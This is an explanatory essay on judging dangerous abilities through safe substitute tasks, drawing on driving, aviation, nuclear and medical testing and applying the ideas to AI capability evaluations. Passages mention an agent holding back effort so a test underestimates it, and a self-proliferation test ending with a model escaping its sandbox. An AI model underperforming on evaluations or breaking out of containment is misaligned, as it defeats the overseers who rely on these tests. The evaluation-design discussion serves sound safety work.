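# Testing dangerous abilities with written, virtual and simulated tests

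## Why test a dangerous ability on a substitute task?

An assessor sometimes needs to know whether a person or a machine could carry out a task that is too dangerous to let them try. Assessors usually set a harmless task that requires much the same skill and reason from the result. For decades, airlines have simulated engine failures to test pilots, and hospitals have had trainees resuscitate mannequins. In the last few years, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the government institutes that examine their products, have let AI systems attack practice computer networks or given them written questions about laboratory work.

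### The terms

A driving test illustrates most of the terms. The *agent* is whoever or whatever the assessor tests. In this example it is a learner driver, but elsewhere it is an AI system that uses tools or controls a vehicle or robot. The *target task* is the real, dangerous task the assessor wants to know about, such as bringing a car out of a skid on an icy motorway at night. A *proxy task* is a harmless substitute, such as an hour on a wet skid pan, a session in a driving simulator or a written paper on braking distances.

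*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation matches the features of the target task that affect performance. A driving simulator with a brake pedal that pushes back like a real one has higher fidelity than a racing game with arrow keys, but the colour of the dashboard makes no difference. A *sandbox* is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Similarly, a new clerk can practise on a copy of the company accounts without changing the real ones.

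*Capability* is what an agent can do when it tries and has suitable tools, and *propensity* is what it tends to do. A learner driver who can keep to the speed limit during a driving test may still speed every day afterwards. The definition of capability includes trying because an agent that makes no effort can produce the same result as one that cannot do the task. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) bases its definition on this condition: a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

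An agent can have too much or too little of a propensity, such as willingness to take risks, whereas more capability never hurts performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second offer is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A reckless agent chooses the third and an over-cautious one chooses the first, even if their arithmetic is perfect.

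A tester can design a test to separate capability from propensity. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI coding agents, pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a "capability twin", a harmless task with the same relevant workflow. The AI system attempts each task in the pair four times. The risky task enters the safety score only if the system completes the twin on all four attempts, so the system gets no credit for behaving safely on tasks it could not have done. A scored task counts as compromised if any of its four risky runs is harmful.

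### Dangerous to fail, dangerous to complete

When a pilot flies or a surgeon operates, failure does the harm. The same is true of machines that move about in the physical world. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because of a small disturbance to its camera image. With a cyberattack or the making of a pathogen, success does the harm, so passing a live test would do real damage. A failed attack leaves the network running, but a successful one steals the data or stops the pumps, even if it was carried out as a test.

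The source of the harm determines what a safe test has to prevent. If failing the task is dangerous, the tester has to keep mistakes from causing injuries. A flight simulator does this by removing the real aircraft, so there is nothing to crash. Dual controls give less complete protection. An instructor lets the pupil fly a real aircraft through the easier parts and takes over when something goes wrong, so the lesson is safer when the pupil is more skilled.

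If a task is dangerous to complete, a live test of it is harmless only when the agent fails, so the test gets riskier as the agent gets better. Stopping the agent just before it succeeds does not solve the problem, because the tester never learns whether it would have managed the last step. The tester therefore has to set up the test so that the agent can succeed without hurting anyone.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives examples of substitute tasks. Testers can check whether an AI system helps someone make a safe biological substance with properties similar to those of a weapon, or whether it can break into a practice server. Sometimes they can also test a real break-in, because the owner of a computer system can authorise the attempt, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone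 a pathogen might infect.

Some tasks can cause harm whether the agent succeeds or fails. For example, an agent trying to spy on machines in a hospital network can shut them down by mistake, so a tester has to guard against incompetent agents as well as capable ones.

### A thousand pilots

Even where a live test is possible, it can do more harm than not testing. Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots, 20 of whom would crash in a certain emergency, but nobody knows which 20. The emergency arises in one career in 100. Putting every pilot through the real emergency would cause 20 crashes, while not testing them would lead to an average of 0.2 crashes over all their careers.

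| What the airline does | Crashes in testing | Expected crashes in service |
|---|---|---|
| Tests everyone in real aircraft | 20 | 0 |
| Tests nobody | 0 | 0.2 |
| Uses a simulator that catches 18 of the 20 | 0 | 0.02 |

With no test, each of the 20 unfit pilots has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting the emergency during their career, which gives 20 × 1/100 = 0.2 expected crashes in total. The live test identifies all 20 but causes 20 crashes. The simulator test misses two, which leaves 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 expected crashes, provided the airline retrains or grounds the other 18.

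So the live test is 100 times worse than doing nothing. The factor would be the same with 5 unfit pilots or 500, because the test turns a 1-in-100 chance of facing the emergency into a certainty for each of them. The simulator does not have to be very good to help, since catching only 2 of the 20 unfit pilots would still bring 0.2 down to 0.18.

This calculation leaves out competent pilots who fail the simulator, and it counts every crash equally, however many people die. If an airliner carries 150 people and a test flight carries only the pilot, the expected deaths are 30 with no test, 20 with live tests and 3 with the simulator. Live testing is then safer than no testing, but the simulator is still the safest option.

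Live testing can do more harm when completing the task is dangerous. The airline loses no more than 20 aircraft in live testing, but if one agent in 1,000 passes a live test in making a pathogen, the harm can spread to any number of people who took no part in the test.

### What else a substitute offers

Some events are too rare to wait for. In the invented airline, 99 pilots in 100 retire without meeting the emergency, so a long record of safe flying is almost no evidence of how they would have handled it. *Simulation in resuscitation teaching and training, an evidence based practice review* describes how simulation lets medical trainees go through rare but devastating events many times, at hours that suit them, without occupying expensive clinical rooms.

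A substitute task also lets the tester keep conditions the same. Surgeons operate on different patients, which makes it hard to say who did better. In patient-safety research, according to *The role of simulation in mixed-methods research*, investigators can vary one or two factors at a time and film the session for raters who do not know the hypothesis to score later. Computer tests allow even more control. A real company would fix a security hole after the first break-in, but in the tests of *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), software restores the sandbox to a stored snapshot before each task, so every AI system starts from the same state. A program then checks the state in which the system leaves the sandbox.

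A substitute task can also be repeated many times. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues remark that an AI system can work through thousands of test items, which is usually infeasible for a person. *V³AST-Bench* runs each of its 212 pairs eight times, for a total of 1,696 runs per system. Testing on that scale reveals behaviour that a handful of trials would miss. For example, an agent that goes wrong once in 100 runs has about a 90% chance of completing ten runs without a fault.

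### From score to capability, and from capability to the target task

An assessor uses a proxy task to judge how an agent would do on a target task that it has not performed. This requires two inferences. The assessor first infers the agent's abilities from its performance on the proxy task, then infers from those abilities how it would do on the target task. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right.

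Harding and Sharadin give the example of testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester shows him some of each and compares his answers with the truth. His score is evidence of how well he can tell them apart, but he might do well because he guessed luckily or had seen the answers, or badly because he was bored or the light was bad. These possibilities cast doubt on the inference from his score to his ability. A separate doubt arises if the tester has only Yuan vases to show him. Even if the score measures Kevin's skill with Yuan vases perfectly, it is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only as far as the two kinds resemble each other.

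Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has a standard formula for the inference to capability, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues apply to AI systems:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

θ is the agent's capability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply the odds of success change with the gap between them. An agent whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, an agent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and an agent one unit below it 27%. The assessor sees only passes and failures, and estimates θ as the value that makes those results most likely. The formula has no term for effort or equipment, so an agent that holds back, or that lacks a tool it would have in real life, gets a low estimate of θ.

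To infer performance on the target task, we must also assume that the same θ governs both tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that test results are significant only if the tested abilities transfer to the environments, tools and permissions of the real case. Tests can understate or overstate the danger. Several moderate abilities may do serious damage when an agent combines them in a suitable workflow, while NIST cautions that a cheap early benchmark may suggest a danger that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm.

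Proxy tasks vary in how well they indicate whether a model has the dangerous ability. NIST describes some that require the same capabilities as the misuse they represent, without the danger. Others cover a single step of the misuse, such as finding and fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malware, or require skills that experts judge to be similar. The loosest proxies are just easier tasks, such as finding security flaws in short snippets of code rather than in whole programs.

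*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers measure how closely a proxy task resembles the dangerous one instead of relying on an expert's judgment. They would describe every task along a set of theoretically chosen dimensions and calculate the distance between tasks. Before using a proxy to judge a distant and dangerous task, they would have to show that it has *predictive validity*, meaning that its scores forecast performance on other tasks, by testing it on tasks close to it. The paper suggests requiring an R² above 0.25 on fresh data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. That is a modest bar for a decision about pathogens, since it can leave nearly three quarters unexplained. Testers also can't check the proxy against the target task, because nobody runs it. Aviation and medicine can make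 this check because their emergencies do sometimes happen, and investigators can compare what people did in them with what the same people did in the simulator.

Educational testers use a longer version of the same chain, from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four assumptions that the assessor makes: the score reflects the performance, the scores together reflect how the person generally performs in test settings, performance in test settings reflects performance in real life, and real-life performance is a sound basis for the decision. Any of these assumptions may be unjustified. Medical educators know the scheme well, but *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* reports that they have typically not collected the evidence that would justify how they use simulation in assessment.

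### How the idea reached AI

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) applied this thinking to the testing of general-purpose AI. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes. The paper pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars already relied on tools for assessing new products. It called for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and separate evaluations of the propensity to use them for harm. Its list of nine capabilities included cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, meaning a system's ability to break out of its environment and pay for its own computing power.

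They left out the risk that a model does an important task badly, because they considered existing tests the best tools for it. As a result, the new field focused almost entirely on tasks that are dangerous to complete. One early proxy for manipulation was Make-me-say, a Google DeepMind game with nothing at stake, in which a language model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word.

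Shevlane and colleagues also asked that the tests be safe to run. They warned that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end with the model actually proliferating outside the sandbox. A pilot's simulator check doesn't produce materials that others can misuse, but they noted that tests of dangerous abilities can. Questions about dangerous work can be used to train another model, and a technique for drawing out a hidden ability works for criminals as well as auditors.

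Shared methods have been slow to develop. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

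## How are people tested for dangerous work, and do the tests predict real performance?

Most drivers, pilots, reactor operators and doctors who pass their tests go on to do the real work, so researchers can sometimes check whether their scores predicted how well they do it.

### Four levels of test

Medical educators sort tests into four levels, known as Miller's pyramid, by how closely they resemble ordinary work. NUS Medicine's *Miller's Pyramid of Assessment* (2025) gives an example of each level for doctors, and driving has rough equivalents.

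| Level | In medicine | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Answers multiple-choice questions on basic science | Answers questions on road signs and stopping distances |
| Knows how | Works out a diagnosis from a described patient's history and test results | Explains how to handle a described junction |
| Shows how | Diagnoses and treats a patient as a demonstration | Drives with an examiner in the car |
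| Does | Treats patients in everyday practice | Drives alone after passing |

Some tests fall between levels. In a video test of reactions to traffic, candidates have to interpret the traffic as it changes, which is more than explaining what to do, but they don't drive a car.

Assessors want to know about the top level, and they can observe some of it directly, for instance by sitting in on a doctor's shift. But the cases arrive in no fixed order, people act differently when they know someone is watching, and the emergencies that matter most may not come up at all.

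The evidence that tests higher up the pyramid predict everyday work better than those lower down is weaker than one would expect from how closely they resemble the work. Resuscitating a mannequin, for example, looks much more like resuscitating a patient than taking a written test does.

### Measuring how well a test predicts

The usual measure of predictive validity is the correlation between people's test scores and some later measure of their real performance. To calculate it, a researcher restates each score as a distance from the average, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores). The researcher then multiplies each person's two figures together and averages the products:

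$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\text{test},i}\; z_{\text{real},i}$$

If people who do well on the test also do well at work, most of the products are positive and r is high. It is 1 when the two sets of figures match perfectly, about 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when good test scores go with poor work.

A correlation (r) is easier to judge as a probability. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average on the test has a 50% chance of being above average at work when r is 0, 60% when r is 0.3, 67% when r is 0.5 and 86% when r is 0.9. R² is the square of r, so the minimum R² of 0.25 that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed for a proxy task corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

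When the outcome is an event, such as a crash, researchers often report a relative risk instead, which is the rate of the event in one group divided by the rate in another.

### Driving: hazards on film

Examiners can't stage hazards such as a child running into the road, so several countries show them to learner drivers on film. In Britain, according to the government's guide to the *Hazard perception test*, candidates watch 14 clips of everyday road scenes and click a mouse when they see a hazard start to develop, meaning something that would make a driver change speed or direction. A parked car, for example, becomes a developing hazard only when its indicator flashes and it starts to pull out.

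Each hazard is worth up to five points, and earlier clicks score more. Wrong clicks lose no points, but a candidate who clicks continuously or in a pattern scores zero. One clip contains two hazards, so there are 15 hazards in all and a maximum of 75 points. The pass mark is 44 for car drivers and 57 for would-be instructors, according to a government post, *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover*. Lorry and bus drivers watch 19 clips and need 67 points out of 100.

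Australian researchers use a version of the hazard perception test with real traffic footage, which Mieran, Hill and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*. Drivers click on the road user who is about to cause trouble, and their score is the average time they take. The researchers also asked the 41 participants, all medicinal cannabis users, how well they thought they had done compared with other local drivers. These self-ratings had no significant correlation with the scores, whether or not the participants had taken the drug, so they are a poor substitute for testing.

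In a video hazard test, a click shows that the driver reacted, but not what the driver reacted to. Whether drivers click also depends on how much danger they think deserves a reaction. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, argue that people used to hazardous roads may see a hazard but not think it worth a click. Their test avoids this problem by cutting each clip to black just as the hazard appears and asking what it was, where it was and what happens next.

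Among 101 drivers who took the test, total scores had a correlation of −0.28 with the number of traffic violations in the previous year, so better scorers tended to have fewer violations. Experienced drivers did much better than novices, but they were also about ten years older on average. When the analysis adjusted for age, sex and education, the share of variation in scores explained by experience fell from 45% to 9%.

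#### Do the scores predict crashes?

Evidence on crashes comes mostly from Britain and Australia. The strongest study, *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011), linked the test records of 20,822 new drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales to crashes in police records. Drivers who had failed the hazard test at least twice before passing had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). The figure was 2.5 for men and 5.53 for drivers from rural and remote areas, but the interval for the rural and remote group, 1.63 to 18.71, is too wide to show how large the increase was.

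The same study also looked at the practical test, taken in a real car with an examiner. People who failed it at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time. So repeated failure on a test using a few minutes of film identified risky drivers about as well as repeated failure on the road, which is not what the pyramid would lead us to expect.

A relative risk of 1.83 is still a poor predictor of whether a particular driver will crash. If 5 in every 100 drivers who passed the first time crashed in the following year, about 9 in every 100 of those who failed repeatedly would crash, and 91 would not.

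Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that Queensland drivers who scored below a cut-off on the test were 25% more likely to crash in the next year, with an interval of 6% to 48%. They counted only crashes that happened while the driver's car was moving and not parking or reversing. However, they chose the cut-off that best separated drivers who crashed from drivers who did not, and a cut-off fitted to the data in this way usually predicts less well for drivers outside the sample.

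Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, written for the Australasian transport agencies, report an even smaller effect in Britain. The test became compulsory there while Wells and colleagues were surveying new drivers, so they could compare drivers who had taken it with drivers who had not. In their first year, those who had passed it reported 3% fewer crashes of the kind that hazard perception might prevent. Among those who passed, the top scorers had a crash rate 4.5% lower than that of the bottom scorers. As in Queensland, drivers reported their own crashes.

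Raftery and Wundersitz describe a study in which Thomas and colleagues tested Californians aged 16 to 18 before and after hazard training. Neither score correlated with the crashes that police recorded over the next 12 months. The training raised test scores a good deal, but it reduced crashes only among the young men. Raftery and Wundersitz warn that such training may help people pass the test without making them safer.

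#### Heavy braking

Few drivers crash in any one year, so some researchers count heavy braking instead, on the theory that a driver who spots trouble late has to brake hard. Hill, Horswill and colleagues (2019), in *Computer-based hazard perception test scores*, used consumer dashcams to record heavy braking and found that test scores predicted how often drivers did it. Botzer and colleagues, whom Raftery and Wundersitz also review, found the same link in 33 students whose phones recorded their braking for six weeks.

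Heavy braking is a proxy too. A driver who brakes sharply for a dog has noticed it, and fast drivers brake harder than slow drivers even when both notice a hazard at the same moment.

### Aviation: from the training flight to the simulator

Airlines once trained pilots for engine failures in real airliners. The instructor pulled an engine back to idle during take-off or landing, and the trainee had to keep control. In March 1967 a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans while a trainee captain was practising an approach with two of its four engines at idle. The crash killed all six people on board and 13 on the ground.

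Two more airliners crashed in this way in the summer of 1969. In June, a Japan Air Lines Convair 880 crashed at Moses Lake, Washington, during a simulated engine failure on take-off, killing three of the five people on board. In July, a TWA Boeing 707 crashed near Atlantic City, killing all five crew. A hydraulic leak developed while one engine was at idle for the exercise, so the crew had to handle a real fault as well as the simulated one.

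A full flight simulator removes this danger. It is an exact copy of one aircraft type's cockpit, mounted on legs that tilt and shake it, with a wide projected view of the outside. A computer uses data from the real aircraft's test flights to calculate how it would respond to the controls. The examiner can fail an engine at the worst moment, watch what the pilot does, then reset the aircraft to the runway and repeat the failure.

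Regulators grade each simulator and decide what an airline may do in it. In the United States, airlines may do almost all of their pilots' training and checking in a simulator with the top grade, Level D. An experienced pilot can even take the flying test there for a type of aircraft they have never flown. Their first flights in the real aircraft can therefore be with passengers on board, supervised by a specially qualified captain.

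Airlines can't easily calculate how well simulator scores correlate with real performance, as researchers have done for drivers. Most pilots never have a serious engine failure outside the simulator, so their scores for handling one can't be compared with how they handle a real one. Scores also vary little among pilots in service, because an airline retrains anyone who fails before letting them fly again. The case for the simulator rests largely on how closely it copies the aircraft, on investigations of the few real emergencies, and on the accidents that no longer happen in training.

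### Nuclear plants: three tests for one licence

Reactor operators cannot rehearse an accident on a working reactor, and they may never face one in their careers. In the United States, candidates for an operator's licence take tests at several levels of the pyramid. They take a written exam on reactor theory and the plant's systems and procedures, then an operating test consisting of simulator scenarios and a walk-through.

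In the simulator, a small crew of candidates runs a replica of the plant's control room while examiners introduce faults. A scenario may begin with a broken instrument or a failed pump and build to a major accident, such as a burst pipe that drains cooling water from the reactor. The examiners watch how each candidate reads the instruments, follows the procedures and talks to the rest of the crew.

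The walk-through tests one person on one task at a time. Some tasks take place in the control room or simulator. For others, the candidate goes out into the plant, finds the right valve or circuit breaker, and explains how to operate it without touching it. This is an odd mix of levels, since the equipment is real but the candidate only describes the action. Examiners can still discover that someone who knows the procedure by heart can't find the valve.

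The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed a weakness in simulator training. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but the instruments seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. The presidential commission on the accident found that the operators' training simulator had not been programmed to reproduce those conditions. They could have passed every exercise on it without facing this problem. US regulators later required simulators that match the operator's own plant.

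Serious accidents are too rare to show whether people with higher scores handle them better. As in aviation, the argument for the licence exam depends mainly on how closely the test matches the work.

### Medicine: actors and real patients

Medicine offers better evidence, because the same candidate can treat both actors and real patients. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* (Moss, Barnett-Harris and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison. Physiotherapists who trained abroad must pass three practical assessments to register in Australia, one each on the heart and lungs, the nervous system, and muscles and joints. The Australian Physiotherapy Council used to hold these assessments in hospitals with whichever patient was available that day.

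For the simulated version, the researchers wrote patient cases that matched the profession's minimum standards and trained actors for three hours to play the patients. As in the hospital, the candidate spent 50 minutes assessing and treating the patient while two experienced assessors watched. The assessors independently graded seven areas, including communication and safety, then agreed on a joint result. The candidate had to pass all seven areas.

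Testing with actors let assessors see how candidates dealt with their own mistakes. In the hospital, an assessor who saw danger could prompt the candidate or stop the session to protect the patient. Mistakes couldn't harm an actor, so the assessors let the candidate continue.

#### The pilot study and the main study

In this crossover trial, every candidate took both kinds of assessment in random order. In the pilot study, 25 candidates each took six assessments, three with actors and three with patients. The correlation between the simulated and real scores was 0.506, and the pass or fail results matched in 73.4% of pairs. The odds of passing with a real patient were almost eight times as high for candidates who passed with the actor as for those who failed (odds ratio 7.857).

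These figures look encouraging, but they come from only 25 candidates, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 2.6 to 24.2. Each candidate contributed three of the 75 pairs of results, so the pairs carry less information than 75 pairs from 75 people would.

In the main study, 144 candidates took all three simulated assessments and one real assessment in a randomly chosen area. The correlation fell to 0.279, the odds ratio to 2.037 and the share of matching results to 58.3%. The correlation was statistically significant only for muscles and joints, at 0.428. It was 0.226 for the heart and lungs and 0.128 for the nervous system.

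The published pass rates, 44.4% with actors and 55.6% with patients, are enough to work out how many candidates got each combination of results:

| | Passed with a real patient | Failed with a real patient |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with an actor | 42 | 22 |
| Failed with an actor | 38 | 42 |

Of the 64 people who passed with an actor, 42 (66%) also passed with a patient, compared with 38 (48%) of the 80 who failed with an actor. The two assessments agreed 58.3% of the time, a small improvement on the 49% expected by chance if they had the same pass rates but were unrelated.

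Moss and colleagues call this a good level of equivalence and conclude that simulation can identify who is competent to practise. The main study shows a real but weak connection. The Council has nevertheless used only simulated assessments since April 2019, and the waiting time has fallen from more than a year to less than two months.

A mismatch doesn't prove the actor gave the wrong answer, because the hospital assessment was also a test, with a single patient who might be easy or difficult. Moss and colleagues found that the written cases covered a wider range of conditions and severity than the hospital cases.

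#### Emergency doctors and dentists

*Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019) compared how trainee emergency doctors in Kingston, Ontario resuscitated simulated and real patients. In both settings, assessors used the same scale to rate how much they would trust each trainee to work unsupervised. The correlation between trainees' average scores in the two settings was 0.630, the highest in any of these studies.

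However, only 17 trainees had enough data, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. The trainees also ranged from first to fifth year, and senior trainees should do better in both settings, so part of the correlation may simply reflect seniority. In the hospital, the trainee and the supervising doctor chose which cases to score, which may help explain why the average score was higher there (4.19, compared with 3.34 in simulation).

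In a much larger study, the tests predicted much less. Andreani, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Do Pre-Clinical Summative Assessments Predict a Student's Clinical Performance?*, followed 484 dental students in Sydney from their written and simulated tests to their work on patients the following year. Written marks had correlations of 0.13 to 0.17 with clinical marks in the three branches of dentistry studied. (The paper labels them r², but one of the figures in the same table is negative, so they must be ordinary correlations.)

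Marks for work on model or extracted teeth were no better at predicting clinical marks. The correlation was 0.15 in restorative dentistry, which includes fillings, and close to zero in gum treatment and root-canal work. In those last two areas, students who did well in the practice exercises were about as likely as other students to get high marks for treating patients.

### Knowledge tests and work samples in ordinary jobs

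Employers have compared test scores with job performance for far more people than medical schools have. For two decades, psychologists relied on Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of this research. It put the validity of work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job, at 0.54 and that of job knowledge tests at 0.48, the same order as in Miller's pyramid.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that most of these figures were too high. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the old and new estimates. The estimated validity of work samples fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and that of job knowledge tests from 0.48 to 0.40. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, have the highest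 new estimate, at 0.42. Years of experience have a validity of only 0.07.

Written knowledge tests now predict job performance better on average than practical work samples, but this ranking is uncertain because results vary between workplaces by more than the gap between the two averages. Sackett and colleagues put the lower end of the usual range of correlations with performance at 0.23 for knowledge tests and 0.21 for work samples. The averages also describe overall performance in ordinary jobs, which may have little to do with how someone copes in an emergency.

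| Test | Real performance | Correlation | Chance that an above-average scorer is above average in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy with actors, pilot (Moss and colleagues) | Assessment with a real patient | 0.51 | 67% |
| Physiotherapy with actors, main study (Moss and colleagues) | Assessment with a real patient | 0.28 | 59% |
| Simulated resuscitation (Weersink and colleagues) | Ratings in the emergency department | 0.63 | 72% |
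| Dental written papers (Andreani and colleagues) | Marks for treating patients | 0.13 to 0.17 | 54% to 55% |
| Dental work on model or extracted teeth (Andreani and colleagues) | Marks for treating patients | −0.01 to 0.15 | 50% to 55% |
| Job knowledge tests (Sackett and colleagues) | Overall job performance | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work samples (Sackett and colleagues) | Overall job performance | 0.33 | 61% |

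The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true in these studies. Unlike the medical figures, the two job figures are corrected for errors in measuring job performance.

A practical test may lose its natural advantage over a written one because it covers so few situations. A written exam can cover dozens of topics in an hour, whereas the Kingston trainees faced at most four simulated patients and the physiotherapists three. With so few cases, a candidate's score depends heavily on whether a familiar one comes up.

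### Why the correlations can be too low

#### Only those who pass do the work

To measure how well a test predicts job performance, researchers would ideally let everyone do the job, including the people who failed. They can't do this with dangerous work. A hospital doesn't let a surgeon who failed an exam operate on patients to check the exam's accuracy. Researchers can only compare the people who passed, whose scores are all fairly high, a limitation called range restriction.

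Being tall is an enormous advantage in basketball, for example, but height is a much weaker predictor of who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

A test looks much less predictive when it is checked only on the people hired. Suppose the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.5 among all applicants. If an employer hires the half who score highest, the correlation among those hired is only 0.33. If the employer hires the top tenth, it is 0.23. The test predicts as well as before, but the correlation is lower because the low scorers, for whom it made the clearest predictions, are missing.

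This probably affects the Sydney dental figures, since the school uses the early tests to decide who is ready to treat patients. It is less of a problem in the driving studies. The New South Wales study counted failed attempts, so people who did badly at first stayed in the data. SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training* reports that Queensland drivers who fail can keep driving for another year with restrictions, such as not driving in the dark. Researchers can therefore count their crashes too.

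A wide range of experience can also raise the correlation. The Kingston study included everyone from near-beginners to doctors about to qualify, which produces a higher correlation than testing trainees from a single year would.

#### Correcting too much

Statisticians can correct for range restriction if they know how widely scores vary among all applicants and among the people hired. The formula reverses the calculation above and turns 0.33 back into 0.5. The error that Sackett and colleagues identified was that earlier researchers had applied the formula in the wrong cases.

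Some studies test applicants and follow the ones who get the job. The range of scores in these studies is restricted, and researchers can measure by how much. But about 80% of the studies tested people who were already employed. Employers had almost never used the test to hire those workers, so their scores usually covered close to the full range. Earlier researchers had measured the restriction in the studies of applicants and applied the same large correction to the studies of existing employees. In the example above, that would inflate a true correlation of 0.33 to 0.5.

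Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for range restriction only when there is a sound basis for estimating it. Critics reply that employees have all been selected in some way, and that most of the new estimates are the old ones without the correction. If the critics are right, the true figures lie between the old and new estimates.

#### Examiners disagree

Scores also contain error, and error weakens correlations. If one examiner gives a candidate 7 and another gives the same performance 5, neither mark can track the candidate's later work perfectly. The standard formula is:

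$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{test}} \times R_{\text{real}}}$$

Each R is a reliability, which is 1 if repeated measurements would agree completely and 0 if they would be unrelated. If the true correlation is 0.5, the reliability of the test is 0.8 and the reliability of the marks given at work is 0.6, the observed correlation is about 0.35.

In Kingston, a second rater scored videos of the simulated cases without knowing the first rater's marks, and their agreement was about 0.6 on this kind of scale. Weersink and colleagues reduced the effect of this disagreement by averaging several cases for most trainees. About 30 teachers marked the Sydney students' work on patients, compared with between two and ten examiners for each simulated test, so the clinical marks may be less consistent than the simulation marks.

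Crash records are an even worse measure of one person's driving, because a careful driver can be hit from behind at a red light and a dangerous one may go a year without a crash. Wood, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, note that poor eyesight is more strongly linked to crashes when researchers count only those that were the driver's fault. Raftery and Wundersitz add that the best measure of hazard perception would be the number of crashes a driver avoids, which nobody records.

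These corrections can't make a test that is unrelated to the work look valid, because a correlation of zero stays zero. But they make it hard to tell how much of a low correlation is due to the test itself. In the Australian trial, the two assessors gave identical grades about 80% of the time with both actors and patients, so disagreement between them can't easily explain a correlation of 0.279. But no candidate took two hospital assessments in the same area with different patients. If results from two real patients would have differed as much as those from an actor and a real patient, the Council lost nothing by switching to actors.

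## What do a pass and a failure each prove?

Swimming one length of a heated pool is easier than swimming ashore from a capsized boat, because the sea is colder and rougher and the shore is further away. Someone who fails in the pool would therefore almost certainly fail at sea, but passing is only weak evidence that they could reach the shore.

When a test is harder than the real task, passing it is strong evidence of ability, and failing it proves very little. Anyone who has swum the English Channel could almost certainly swim to a nearby beach, but most people who could reach the beach would fail to swim the Channel.

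Most proxy tasks for dangerous abilities are easier than the real task. A written question about laboratory work, for example, doesn't require steady hands. But a proxy can also be harder. In the Australian physiotherapy trial, fewer candidates passed with an actor than with a real patient, and almost half of those who failed with the actor passed with the patient.

### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change an assessor's mind. It combines the chance the assessor gave the ability before the test with how often able and unable agents pass. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% chance that an agent can do the target task. The proxy task is fairly easy: agents that can do the target task pass it 90% of the time, and agents that can't do the target task pass it 30% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the agent is able is:

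$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.03$$

The top line is the chance that the agent is able and fails anyway. The bottom line adds the chance that it is unable and fails. The sum is easier to follow with 1,000 agents of this kind:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the target task | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Unable to do the target task | 240 | 560 | 800 |

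Of the 580 agents that fail, only 20 (about 3%) are able. Of the 420 that pass, 180 (43%) are able. So a pass more than doubles the assessor's estimate of the chance that an agent is able, from 20% to 43%, but the agent is still more likely to be unable.

Now suppose the test is harder than reality, so that agents with the ability pass only 30% of the time and agents without it pass 2% of the time. A pass raises the chance that an agent has the ability from 20% to 79%, while a failure lowers it only to 15%.

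The assessor's starting estimate matters too. With the easy test, the results are:

| Chance of ability before the test | After a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 43% |
| 50% | 13% | 75% |
| 80% | 36% | 92% |

If an earlier version of an AI system nearly managed the task, an assessor might reasonably start with a probability of 50% or higher that the new version is dangerous. A failure would then still leave a serious chance that it is dangerous, even though the same failure was reassuring about a weak system.

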